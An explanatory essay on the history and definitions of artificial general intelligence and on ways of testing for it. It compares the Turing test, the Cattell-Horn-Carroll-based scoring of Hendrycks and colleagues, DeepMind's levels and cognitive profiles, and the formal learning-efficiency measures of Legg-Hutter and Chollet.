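# Benchmarks, personal judgement and the definition of AGI

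## What AGI means and why it is hard to test for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with broad, human-level cognitive ability. The term distinguishes such a system from narrow ones, such as chess programs, which do one thing well and nothing else. Researchers have used the term for more than twenty years, and several AI companies have made AGI their stated goal, but they have never agreed on how broad the ability must be or which humans the system should be compared with. People with the same facts about a system can therefore disagree about whether it is AGI.

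On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduced GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate a computer, write software and complete long tasks from start to finish. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that people looking back in a few years might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" in a post that Free Press Journal's *AGI Has Arrived* covers, but he did not define the term. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued, in remarks that appear in Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), that Astra still falls short of the conventional definitions and that announcing AGI without first defining it only confuses the debate.

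Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials either. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that when a reporter asked Brockman whether he was announcing AGI, he answered that the word had become more of a spiritual concept, tied to the company's mission. The commentary concludes that AGI is not here yet, because a system that had really crossed the line would have ended the argument. This doesn't quite follow. A system that met every definition in use might well end the argument, but one that meets some and fails others will keep it going. The argument over Astra shows at most that Astra is the second kind of system.

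### From running a mine to working at a computer

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how new technology would affect the balance between military powers. He used it to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that reason with general knowledge, and that can stand in for a human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. His examples included organizing and running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, and planning a battle. He cared mainly about whether the machine could replace the person, and did not require consciousness or any competence beyond what the job needs.

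Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on systems with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. "Real AI" seemed too controversial for the title, so Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, says that he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years afterwards. In an interview, MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), he recalled that the phrase lacked pizazz but beat the other suggestions. He also saw early on that it would cause trouble, because no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means outside abstract mathematics.

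After Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, some AI researchers felt that their colleagues were spending too much effort on single games and losing sight of broadly capable machines. They took up the term "AGI" in response, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative because it implied that everyone outside the AGI camp was wasting their time. From the start, then, people who used the term were expressing a view about which research deserved respect as well as describing what they hoped to build.

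The ambition is older than the name, and it used to include the body. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Robots then proved much harder to build than programs that calculate. As it became plain that machines would go on struggling to handle objects, Mitchell says, common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* adds a further and more recent step, to only the economically valuable part of that computer work. (Science News also dates the term to the mid-20th century, which is right for the ambition and wrong for the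 words.)

*AGI*, a 2025 briefing from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives the common definition as a system that matches or exceeds human-level capabilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. METR itself uses a stricter definition, under which an AI must do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, including complicated projects that take months. Gubrud's mine manager could perhaps still qualify under either definition, but it is less clear whether his pilot would.

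One can see the narrowing as a retreat. The newsletter essay *agi (disambiguation)* records a complaint that companies weaken the definition until current models fit it. But a decent argument for leaving the body out of the definition predates all of these companies.

### Turing's substitute question

An operational definition specifies a procedure and a result, and the term applies whenever the procedure gives that result. For example, a person counts as "qualified to drive" if an examiner passes them on a driving test. Two people with different ideas of good driving can still agree on who passed.

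*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) is the best-known attempt to treat machine intelligence this way. Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" but dropped it within a paragraph, because answering it from the ordinary use of the words would take something like an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator exchanges typed messages with them to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often with the machine as with the man.

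Turing used typed text to separate a person's physical capacities from their intellectual ones, so that a machine would not be penalised for lacking human skin or a human voice. He compared this with not penalising a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He had left out physical tasks on principle half a century before the AGI researchers began to drop them.

He also made two forecasts. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He also believed that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Only the first forecast can be tested by experiment, and researchers have since reported that language models pass versions of the test. The second has proved less accurate,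 since people who call a machine generally intelligent in 2026 are still often contradicted.

In 1956, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy took Turing's game as a definition of thinking. They praised it for being operational, but objected that a machine with a large enough dictionary of stored replies would pass without thinking. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, answers that Turing offered a criterion for thinking, not a definition. On Copeland's reading, passing is good evidence of thinking, but failing proves little. Turing himself granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still lose the game because it behaved so unlike a person.

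The same asymmetry appears in the tests people have proposed for AGI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, lists four in *What is AGI?*. The first requires a program to fool half the judges in a thirty-minute conversation that includes sound and pictures. The second requires a robot to walk into an average American house and work out how to make coffee. The third requires a machine to enrol at a university, take classes and earn a degree. The fourth requires machines to show they can do the economically important jobs that people do. These tests do not form a single scale of difficulty, although MIRI seems to list them from easiest to hardest. A program without a body would fail the coffee test however good its university marks, and we would learn nothing about its mind from that failure.

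Passing a test can also mislead. In 1958 Newell and colleagues wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. They added that there might be a device that was to human thought what the wheel is to the leg. Such a device did turn out to exist, and machines overtook the best human players without gaining general intelligence. Chess was a good test of chess ability, but it was a mistake to assume that a machine could play well only by thinking as people do, and that a machine that thought this way could also do everything else people can.

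Much of the current evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that let researchers compare systems. A benchmark becomes part of an operational definition of AGI only if somebody also declares that a certain score is enough. Benchmarks always test a model together with a harness, the software that controls what input the model receives, what information it retains and what actions it can take.

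The harness can greatly affect a model's score. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, the same model, Astra, scored 99.9% in one setup and 62.7% in another. Business Standard explains that the higher score came from a custom harness that let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The standard harness removes that reasoning after every move, so that models from different companies compete on equal terms. It is debatable which score describes "the system". One reason to use the higher score is that a person who had to forget their plan after each move would also do badly. But comparing Astra with its rivals requires the lower score.

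### Six choices inside one phrase

AGI is commonly defined in words close to "can do almost all cognitive tasks a human can". This definition leaves at least six things undecided, which makes it hard to test for.

Definitions of human-level AI differ in which humans they use for comparison. The lowest level of a scale that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023 compares a system with an unskilled person, while METR asks for expert-level performance. MIRI doubts that any single person could pass the vocational exams for a long list of important jobs. If that is right, no human meets a definition that requires expert performance in every field. Such a high standard may still be useful, for instance for judging how a machine could affect the labour market, but "human-level" is a misleading name for it because it compares the machine with humanity's combined skills.

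Deciding which tasks to test is no easier. *agi (disambiguation)* asks whether a cognitive task is doing one's taxes, writing a poem, negotiating a salary or falling in love, and the usual definitions do not answer the question. Scientific American notes that the DeepMind researchers left open which tasks to use and how many separate a general system from a narrow one. In the same article, the psychologist Gary Lupyan adds that tests of general intelligence reflect the values and conditions of their time. Schoolchildren now pass calculus classes that would have been out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, but this does not mean that the children are more intelligent.

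Even with an agreed list of tasks, "almost all" has no meaning until someone decides what counts as one task. Suppose a system manages eight of ten tasks, or 80%. If someone splits each of the two failed tasks into five smaller ones, as one might split "plan a trip" into routes, bookings, budget and so on, and the system fails all of those, it manages 8 of 18 tasks, or 44%.

A test for AGI also needs a rule for combining results from different tasks. An average lets excellent mathematics offset helplessness at something else. Counting passes ignores the margin by which each task was passed or failed. Judging by the weakest result is the strictest rule, and it suits cases where the machine must replace a person and nobody is there to cover the gaps. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI" assembled from the best narrow programs, superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most. It might get a good average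 if the list of tasks favoured its strengths. But MIRI also observes that individual people are far above average at only a few tasks and mediocre or terrible at most, so a weakest-result rule strict enough to exclude the Kludge AI would probably exclude people too.

The claim that an AI system "can do" a task might mean that it succeeds once, half the time, or nearly always. Huxiu reports that Astra can handle jobs of up to 12 hours alone if it needs to succeed 50% of the time, but only 70 minutes if it needs to succeed 80% of the time. Huxiu's piece is a commentary that gives these figures second-hand, so they deserve some caution. If they are roughly right, whether Astra can do a day's work without being checked depends on the success rate required.

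Whether a system can do a task also depends on how much time, money and help it is allowed. In a 1952 discussion with Turing, the mathematician Max Newman said that one could easily write a routine to analyse every possible game of chess, if one didn't mind waiting thousands of millions of years for the answer. He said that solving a problem has to mean solving it in a reasonable time, and Turing agreed that this was the real technical difficulty. When OpenAI's earlier model o3 took the first ARC-AGI benchmark, it used about $30 of computing per task in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one, according to Science News. An economist might fairly say that a system can't do a task if using it costs a hundred times as much as hiring a person, though a psychologist might not care. A model with a search engine, a calculator and a person who catches its mistakes is also a different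 candidate from the model alone.

The last choice is between skill and the ability to learn. Most people cannot fly an airplane, but many could learn to, and we do not consider them less intelligent because they have not. When we say what "a human can do", we often mean what a human could learn to do. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, bases his account of intelligence on this ability and measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Tests of existing skill do not capture the difference. Mitchell objects to giving machines the bar exam because the result does not separate a system that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly. However, an employer who needs a contract drafted today may not care how the drafter acquired the skill.

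### One invented system under eight rules

An example shows how much hangs on these choices. The system in it is invented, and so are the scores.

The test has ten tasks, each worth 100 points. A median adult scores 50 on every task, and an expert in the task scores 80. The system scores 90 on five tasks, 60 on three and 0 on the last two. Its average is 63, and it beats the median adult on eight tasks and the experts on five.

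| Rule for calling a system AGI | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Beats the median adult on more than half the tasks | 8 of 10 | Yes |
| Beats the median adult on at least nine tasks in ten | 8 of 10 | No |
| Beats the median adult on average score | 63 against 50 | Yes |
| At least equals the median adult on every task | Fails 2 | No |
| Beats experts on at least half the tasks | 5 of 10 | Yes |
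| Reaches expert level on the vast majority of tasks, as METR asks | 5 of 10 | No |
| Beats experts on average score | 63 against 80 | No |
| Learns a new task as fast as a person does | No measurement | Open |

Everyone who uses this table agrees on the scores. Two people may both compare the system with a median adult, task by task, and still reach different conclusions because one reads "almost all" as most and the other as nine in ten. The scores also can't show how quickly the system learns, because all ten results come from one moment. Measuring that would require another experiment, perhaps teaching the system the two tasks it failed and timing its progress against a human beginner's. To apply OpenAI's definition, which is based on economically valuable work, they would first need a price for each task.

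It also matters which two tasks the system failed. Few people will mind if it failed tasks they rarely need, but if it can't remember last week's instructions, it may be useless for much of the work it seems able to do, judging by its other eight scores. Under Gubrud's standard, a single failure could be decisive if mines and factories need the missing ability.

Even the favourable verdicts can be wrong if the system is unreliable. Suppose one of the ten tasks is a bookkeeping job with 20 steps, and the benchmark marks each step separately. The system gets 95% of steps right. If the job succeeds only when every step is right, and errors are independent, the system has about a 36% chance of completing it (0.95^20). To complete four jobs in five, it would need to get nearly 99% of steps right.

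A person given the same job might get only 90% of steps right at the first attempt but notice and repair nine mistakes out of ten. After the repairs, 99% of steps are right, and the person completes about 82% of the jobs. A benchmark that scores first attempts at single steps puts the system ahead, 95% to 90%, even though the person finishes far more jobs. If three of the system's eight wins over the median adult would become losses when finished jobs are scored, it has only five wins left and no longer beats the median adult on more than half the tasks.

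The calculation can also understate what a system can do. Errors are rarely independent, and a system that caught and repaired half of its own mistakes would finish about 60% of the jobs. Five fresh attempts at the same job would give an 89% chance of at least one error-free run, but a person or program would have to pick out the right one. This again raises the question of whether a success achieved with help counts as the system's own.

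We cannot make these choices by measurement, and people have responded to that in different ways. Some researchers make the choices in advance and publish a test, which may cover the range of human abilities, the speed of learning or the performance of paid work. Others would trust the people who use a system to recognise general intelligence, much as Justice Potter Stewart said of obscenity that he knew it when he saw it. Some philosophers reject both scores and impressions because they think that intelligence depends on what goes on inside a system and that we cannot learn enough about this from behaviour. Still others object to the term itself. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, and she regards AGI as little more than a good marketing slogan.

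## Scoring a system against the range of human abilities

Anyone who writes a test for AGI has to decide which abilities count. Psychologists have been listing human mental abilities for more than a century, and because their aim was to describe people, they did not choose the abilities to make any AI system look good or bad. A researcher who uses their list can therefore answer the complaint that definitions of AGI keep shifting to fit the latest model.

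The list also helps show what a system lacks. A job or an exam draws on many abilities at once, so a candidate can often make up for weak abilities with strong ones. This is much harder on a test of one narrow ability, such as repeating a list of words after a delay. If general intelligence means having the abilities that people have, it seems sensible to test them one at a time.

### The psychologists' map

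The usual list of human abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC), named after three psychologists. The theory is based on how people's scores on different tests are related. If a thousand people take fifty short tests, those who can define rare words will probably also do well on general knowledge, but their scores on mentally rotating shapes will be less closely related. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding clusters of tests whose scores tend to rise and fall together, and psychologists treat each cluster as the sign of an ability that its tests share.

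In 1993 John Carroll surveyed the studies that had used the method and arranged the abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The top layer is a single general factor, because people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others.

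*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turned this map into a test for machines. It defines AGI as a system whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. The test has ten domains worth 10% each, and only a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. Gary Marcus, a co-author, later denied that Astra was AGI.

| Domain | Examples of what the tests ask for | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
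|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete; the aims of the Congress of Vienna | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding typos; answering questions about a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Logic puzzles; planning a trip under constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Putting nonsense words in order; following a film | 2 | 4 |
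| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation; keeping to a user's preferences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Describing pictures; rotating shapes; solving mazes | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech; hearing rhymes; repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying text quickly; reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
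| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain divides its points among smaller items. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction (finding a hidden rule from examples) is worth 4 points, deduction is worth 2, and theory of mind (working out what somebody else knows) is worth 2. One theory of mind question asks whether a shopper who picks up a can of crisps is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. Planning and adaptation are worth 1 point each, and the adaptation item is a card game in which the player must discover the sorting rule from feedback alone. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation, for a total of 7 out of 10.

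GPT-5 averaged 97% in the three domains closest to schoolwork (knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics) and 40% in the other seven. Researchers call a profile jagged when it combines very strong results with failures at things people find easy. Of the 30 points separating GPT-5 from GPT-4, 12 came from handling pictures and sound, where GPT-4 had scored nothing. Neither model scored anything for storing new memories, a deficit that Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia.

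These scores are from 2025. OpenAI has released stronger models since then, so 57% doesn't indicate what Astra would score. Hendrycks and colleagues expected progress, but thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

The test consists of task descriptions rather than a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Anyone can try the tasks on a model by hand, and graders can use the best datasets available at the time. This gives some protection against companies that train their models on the test questions, because a grader can rephrase the questions or write new ones. But two graders can give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and reply that readers can decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. They may be right, but this is still a weakness in a definition that is supposed to settle disputes, because graders bring back some of the personal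 judgement that a test was meant to remove.

### Adding up the ten scores

GPT-5's domain scores, each out of ten, are 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3. They add up to 57 out of 100. Their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is 0 because one of the scores is 0. The lowest score is also 0. GPT-5 is therefore either more than halfway to AGI or at zero, depending on how the scores are combined.

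Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. They acknowledge that a plain average fits this comparison badly, since a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would be badly impaired. They recommend publishing the ten scores beside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and builds the objection into the score itself. The formula is a generalized mean:

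M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores as percentages, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the plain average. Low scores weigh more as p falls. At p = 0, where the formula above would divide by zero, the geometric mean takes its place, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. With a very large negative p, only the weakest score matters. Fourati then averages the result over the whole range from −1 to 1:

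C = ½ ∫₋₁¹ M(p) dp

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (plain average) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| p = 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 16 |
| p = −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| p = −1 (harmonic mean) | 0 | 0 |
| C (average over the range) | 7 | 24 |

(The plain average of 58 is one point above the figure in the December 2025 revision of *A Definition of AGI*.)

GPT-5 has a zero among its scores, which would make its geometric mean 0. The third row gives 16 because Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from breaking down. The result depends on the number chosen. On the published scores, the geometric mean is about 15 if the replacement is a millionth of full marks, about 31 if it is a thousandth, and about 39 if it is a hundredth. Giving GPT-5 one point in a hundred for memory storage would therefore raise its geometric mean from 0 to about 39, but its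 plain average by a tenth of a point.

Fourati considers a larger change, a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise identical. The plain average would rise from 57 to 60, and the geometric mean from 0 to 54. A jump that large makes sense if poor memory holds back every other ability, but it is harder to defend as a general rule. A person deaf from birth could score zero for auditory processing, which would make her geometric mean zero, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence.

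Fourati supports the stricter measure by pointing out that its score for GPT-5, 24%, is closer than the plain average, 58%, to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard puzzle benchmark on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to each other, and an easier benchmark could have matched the plain average just as well.

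The equal weights in the plain average are also arbitrary. If the three schoolwork domains counted for 20% each and the other seven shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5 would score 74%. If the three counted for 10% in total, it would score 46%. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to reward breadth and that other weights could be reasonable.

Under each of these rules, a system scores 100% only if it gets full marks on every item, so the disagreement over averages is about how far a system is from AGI. The definition already applies the strictest possible rule for whether a system is AGI, since a single failed item disqualifies it. Many well-educated adults would probably fail too. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested area, which is more than having a college degree.

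### Levels, floors and profiles

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, proposed an alternative to a single score. Their "Levels of AGI" scheme places a system on a grid of performance and generality. The performance levels run from "emerging" through "competent" and "expert" up to superintelligence, and are based on percentiles of human performance. A chess engine would rank very high for performance but count as narrow.

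People can still disagree about where a system belongs on the grid. *AGI Defined*, a summary written at the time of the proposal, reports that the DeepMind researchers considered the large multimodal models of the day "emerging AGI". But *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes the same researchers as rating those systems competent but narrow, and not AGI at any level. The accounts may conflict because a model can be competent at some tasks but only emerging across the whole range.

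Morris returned to the problem with another group in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026). They treat the level of AGI as a floor of general capability, which a system exceeds where it is especially strong. They propose measuring this unevenness, or "jaggedness", separately from the level. They trace the word to a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who found that the tasks AI could do were not the ones that seemed easy to people.

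They take a model's score on each task, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation. They cap the result at 3 in either direction so that one extremely superhuman score cannot dominate the rest. The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of these results across tasks, so a lower index means more even performance. In a worked example with two tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in competition mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above average in both, by 2.29 and 0.47, and its index fell to 0.91.

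Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration of the method, and the result depends heavily on which humans the model is compared with. The people in the mathematics comparison are experts. Against ordinary adults, the older model would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, and its index would be about 2.0. A low index doesn't by itself show that a model is capable, because a model that was equally worse than people at everything would score a perfect 0.

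The 2023 grid did not specify which tasks to use. A third DeepMind team, which included Morris and Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, addressed this in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) lists ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the first eight.

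The DeepMind list also has ten entries, but they differ from the ten that Hendrycks and colleagues use. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed as many points as reasoning. The DeepMind team would measure speed but does not count it as a faculty, partly because it depends on hardware. The DeepMind list also has separate entries for attention, metacognition and social cognition, which have no domain of their own in the earlier test. Both teams started from the study of human minds, which evidently leaves a good deal of choice about what to include.

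In the DeepMind procedure, evaluators first give the system a wide set of tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private and have an independent party check them. They then give the same tasks, instructions and tools to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they report the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts, including *A Definition of AGI*, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance, which the second step is meant to supply.

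The result is a cognitive profile with no overall total. A system below the human median in any faculty has a significant weakness. A system above the median in all ten faculties can match at least half the sample in each one and will probably do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone. Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions about such a system.

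The middle standard is harder to meet than it looks. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all of them (0.5^10). Human abilities are positively correlated, which raises the share. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores were normally distributed, the share would be one in eleven, so a person who met the standard would still be far from a typical adult.

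Burnell and colleagues' proposal is a careful design for a measurement, but nobody has yet run the whole procedure on a real system. The profiles they draw are of hypothetical systems. They say that good tests are largely missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

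### Whether machine abilities go together as human ones do

Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a number called *g*, the general factor, which typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores across a set of tests. Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* is a cause, such as some basic efficiency of the brain, or only a summary of many abilities that overlap and help each other to develop.

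Test designers can sample abilities because people who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on others. Someone who solves three reasoning puzzles will probably solve a fourth, and is unlikely to be hopeless at vocabulary. A machine could break this pattern. GPT-5 had full marks in calculus and could not remember yesterday's conversation, which would be a very strange combination in a student. Researchers have to test machines to find out whether a general factor, *g*, exists among them.

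Krakauer treated models as if they were people taking a set of tests. He collected scores for 39 language models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so the main analysis covers 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. He then used principal component analysis to find the single weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models. If models differed only in overall strength, that sum would capture all of that variation.

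The general factor captured 90% of the variation, well above the human range. This is partly because newer models are better at nearly everything, and when Krakauer removed that trend, the figure fell to 77%. He also compared models of roughly the same age. The general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. This is the "fall" in his title, and he attributes it to companies beginning to specialise instead of following one recipe. For the next four models, he gets 64% on a smaller set of four benchmarks, but he does not claim that this figure is statistically reliable.

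The fall in correlations may reflect real specialisation, or the tests may have become too easy. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two groups of seven models. As models approach the top of a test, their scores differ less, and this alone can weaken correlations. With so few models, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

Krakauer also reports that most of the remaining correlations are negative once he subtracts the general factor, and he concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But when five tests contribute almost equally to a common factor, as these do, subtracting it leaves remainders that must sum to about zero. This alone produces an average correlation of around −0.25, close to the −0.24 he finds, so the negative average is not evidence of a trade-off. The pattern of the pairs may still be meaningful, as hard mathematics goes with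 hard science and school arithmetic goes with programming.

A strong general factor is compatible with the jagged profile. It means that a model that scores higher than others on one test tends to do so on other tests, but that model can still be better at some things than at others. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, seven of the ten domain scores in *A Definition of AGI* rose and none fell, yet memory storage stayed at zero. Krakauer could not have detected that gap, because all five of his main benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics, science or code, and none tests hearing or memory from one day to the next.

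An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which he cites, covered 591 models and found a general factor that explained 66% of the variance in test scores. They proposed calling it general *achievement* because it looked more like accumulated knowledge than the ability to reason about new problems.

Defenders of the human list can accept most of this. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a definition of human-level AI has to start from people because they are the only example of general intelligence we have. Burnell and colleagues add that they care about what a system can do, not how it does it. They grant that some parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines and that machines have abilities people lack. If the question is whether a system can do what people can do, a list of human abilities is the right checklist, however the system works.

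This reply is partly right, because a checklist does not need *g*. But using the tests as a checklist gives up some of what made them attractive in psychology. A few items can stand for a whole ability in people because decades of data show that scores on those items correlate. Unless someone has checked that the same connection holds in machines, a machine that passes the items has mainly shown that it can pass those items. Morris and colleagues make a similar point about practical use, that strengths and weaknesses in a cognitive profile may not carry over to real tasks.

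The human list also leaves open whether a system may reach the same result by other means. A model with no lasting memory can reread a long record of earlier conversations, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are expensive and break down when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Krakauer thinks testing a model without its tools is as artificial as judging a literate person while forbidding them to write anything down. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, tools included, and give the human sample the same tools, but they admit that a memory test taken with a search engine no longer measures memory. The workarounds matter less if they keep working as tasks get longer, which researchers can test without a theory of human intelligence.

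A list of human abilities treats learning as one ability among many. Even on a generous count, only 15 of the 100 points in *A Definition of AGI* depend on learning something new during the test: 10 for memory storage, 4 for induction and 1 for adaptation. A system could earn the other 85 largely with what it already knew from training. The test includes Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, though he would put learning at the centre.

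## Scoring how well a system learns new tasks

Some researchers would give learning all 100 points. They regard knowledge and practised skill as products of intelligence, and want to measure how well a system handles tasks it wasn't prepared for. Everyday usage gives this view some support. We call a new employee bright for working out an unfamiliar job in a day, even if colleagues with ten years' practice still do it better.

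A test of how well a system learns new tasks is hard to build, because it must consist of particular tasks, and developers can prepare a system for any task they know about. Designers can avoid this by defining intelligence over all possible tasks, but nobody can run that test. If they keep inventing new tasks instead, they never finish the test.

### A sum over every possible environment

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave an exact definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They describe an agent that acts in an environment, such as a maze or a card game, and receives observations and rewards in return. The agent is intelligent to the degree that it earns reward across a wide range of environments:

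Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence. The sum runs over every environment μ whose behaviour a computer program could generate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment. The environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with every extra bit.

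If the shortest programs for three environments are 3, 5 and 10 bits long, their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.9, 0.5 and 0 in them scores about 0.128. An agent that earns 0.5, 0.9 and 1 scores about 0.092, although it does better in two of the three.

The weights have to shrink somehow, or a sum over infinitely many environments could grow without limit. Legg and Hutter justify their choice of weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The objection seems fair, because Occam's razor is advice about what to believe, and Legg and Hutter would need a further argument to show that success in simple environments should count for more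 than success in complicated ones.

Each agent has one correct score once the programming language is fixed, but nobody can calculate it. Confirming K requires checking that no shorter program generates the same environment. Some of those shorter programs run forever, and no general method can identify them all. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure only asymptotically computable, meaning that a longer calculation can approach the true value but never determine it exactly. For a practical version, they sampled short random programs in a very simple language, let an agent act in each one, and averaged its rewards.

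The score also depends on the reference machine, in effect the programming language used to measure K, so choosing a language still means choosing how much each task counts. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess would have a very short program and a large weight, and a chess engine would look highly intelligent. The shortest programs for the same task in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a fixed amount, because one can always add a translator. But if the translator takes 20 bits, an environment's weight can change by a factor of about a million (2^20).

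The formula doesn't refer to people, so it could in principle rank any machine or animal. But nobody knows what a person would score, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to know whether a system is AGI.

### Why Chollet does not count skill alone

Legg and Hutter's formula measures the reward an agent earns but not how it became able to earn it, which Chollet considers the most important part. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a given task if they supply enough training data or build in enough knowledge. Shannon and McCarthy's machine, which has a dictionary of stored replies, is the extreme case of this.

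Chollet's formula therefore rewards efficient learning. In simplified form:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [skill reached × difficulty of generalizing ÷ (priors + experience)]

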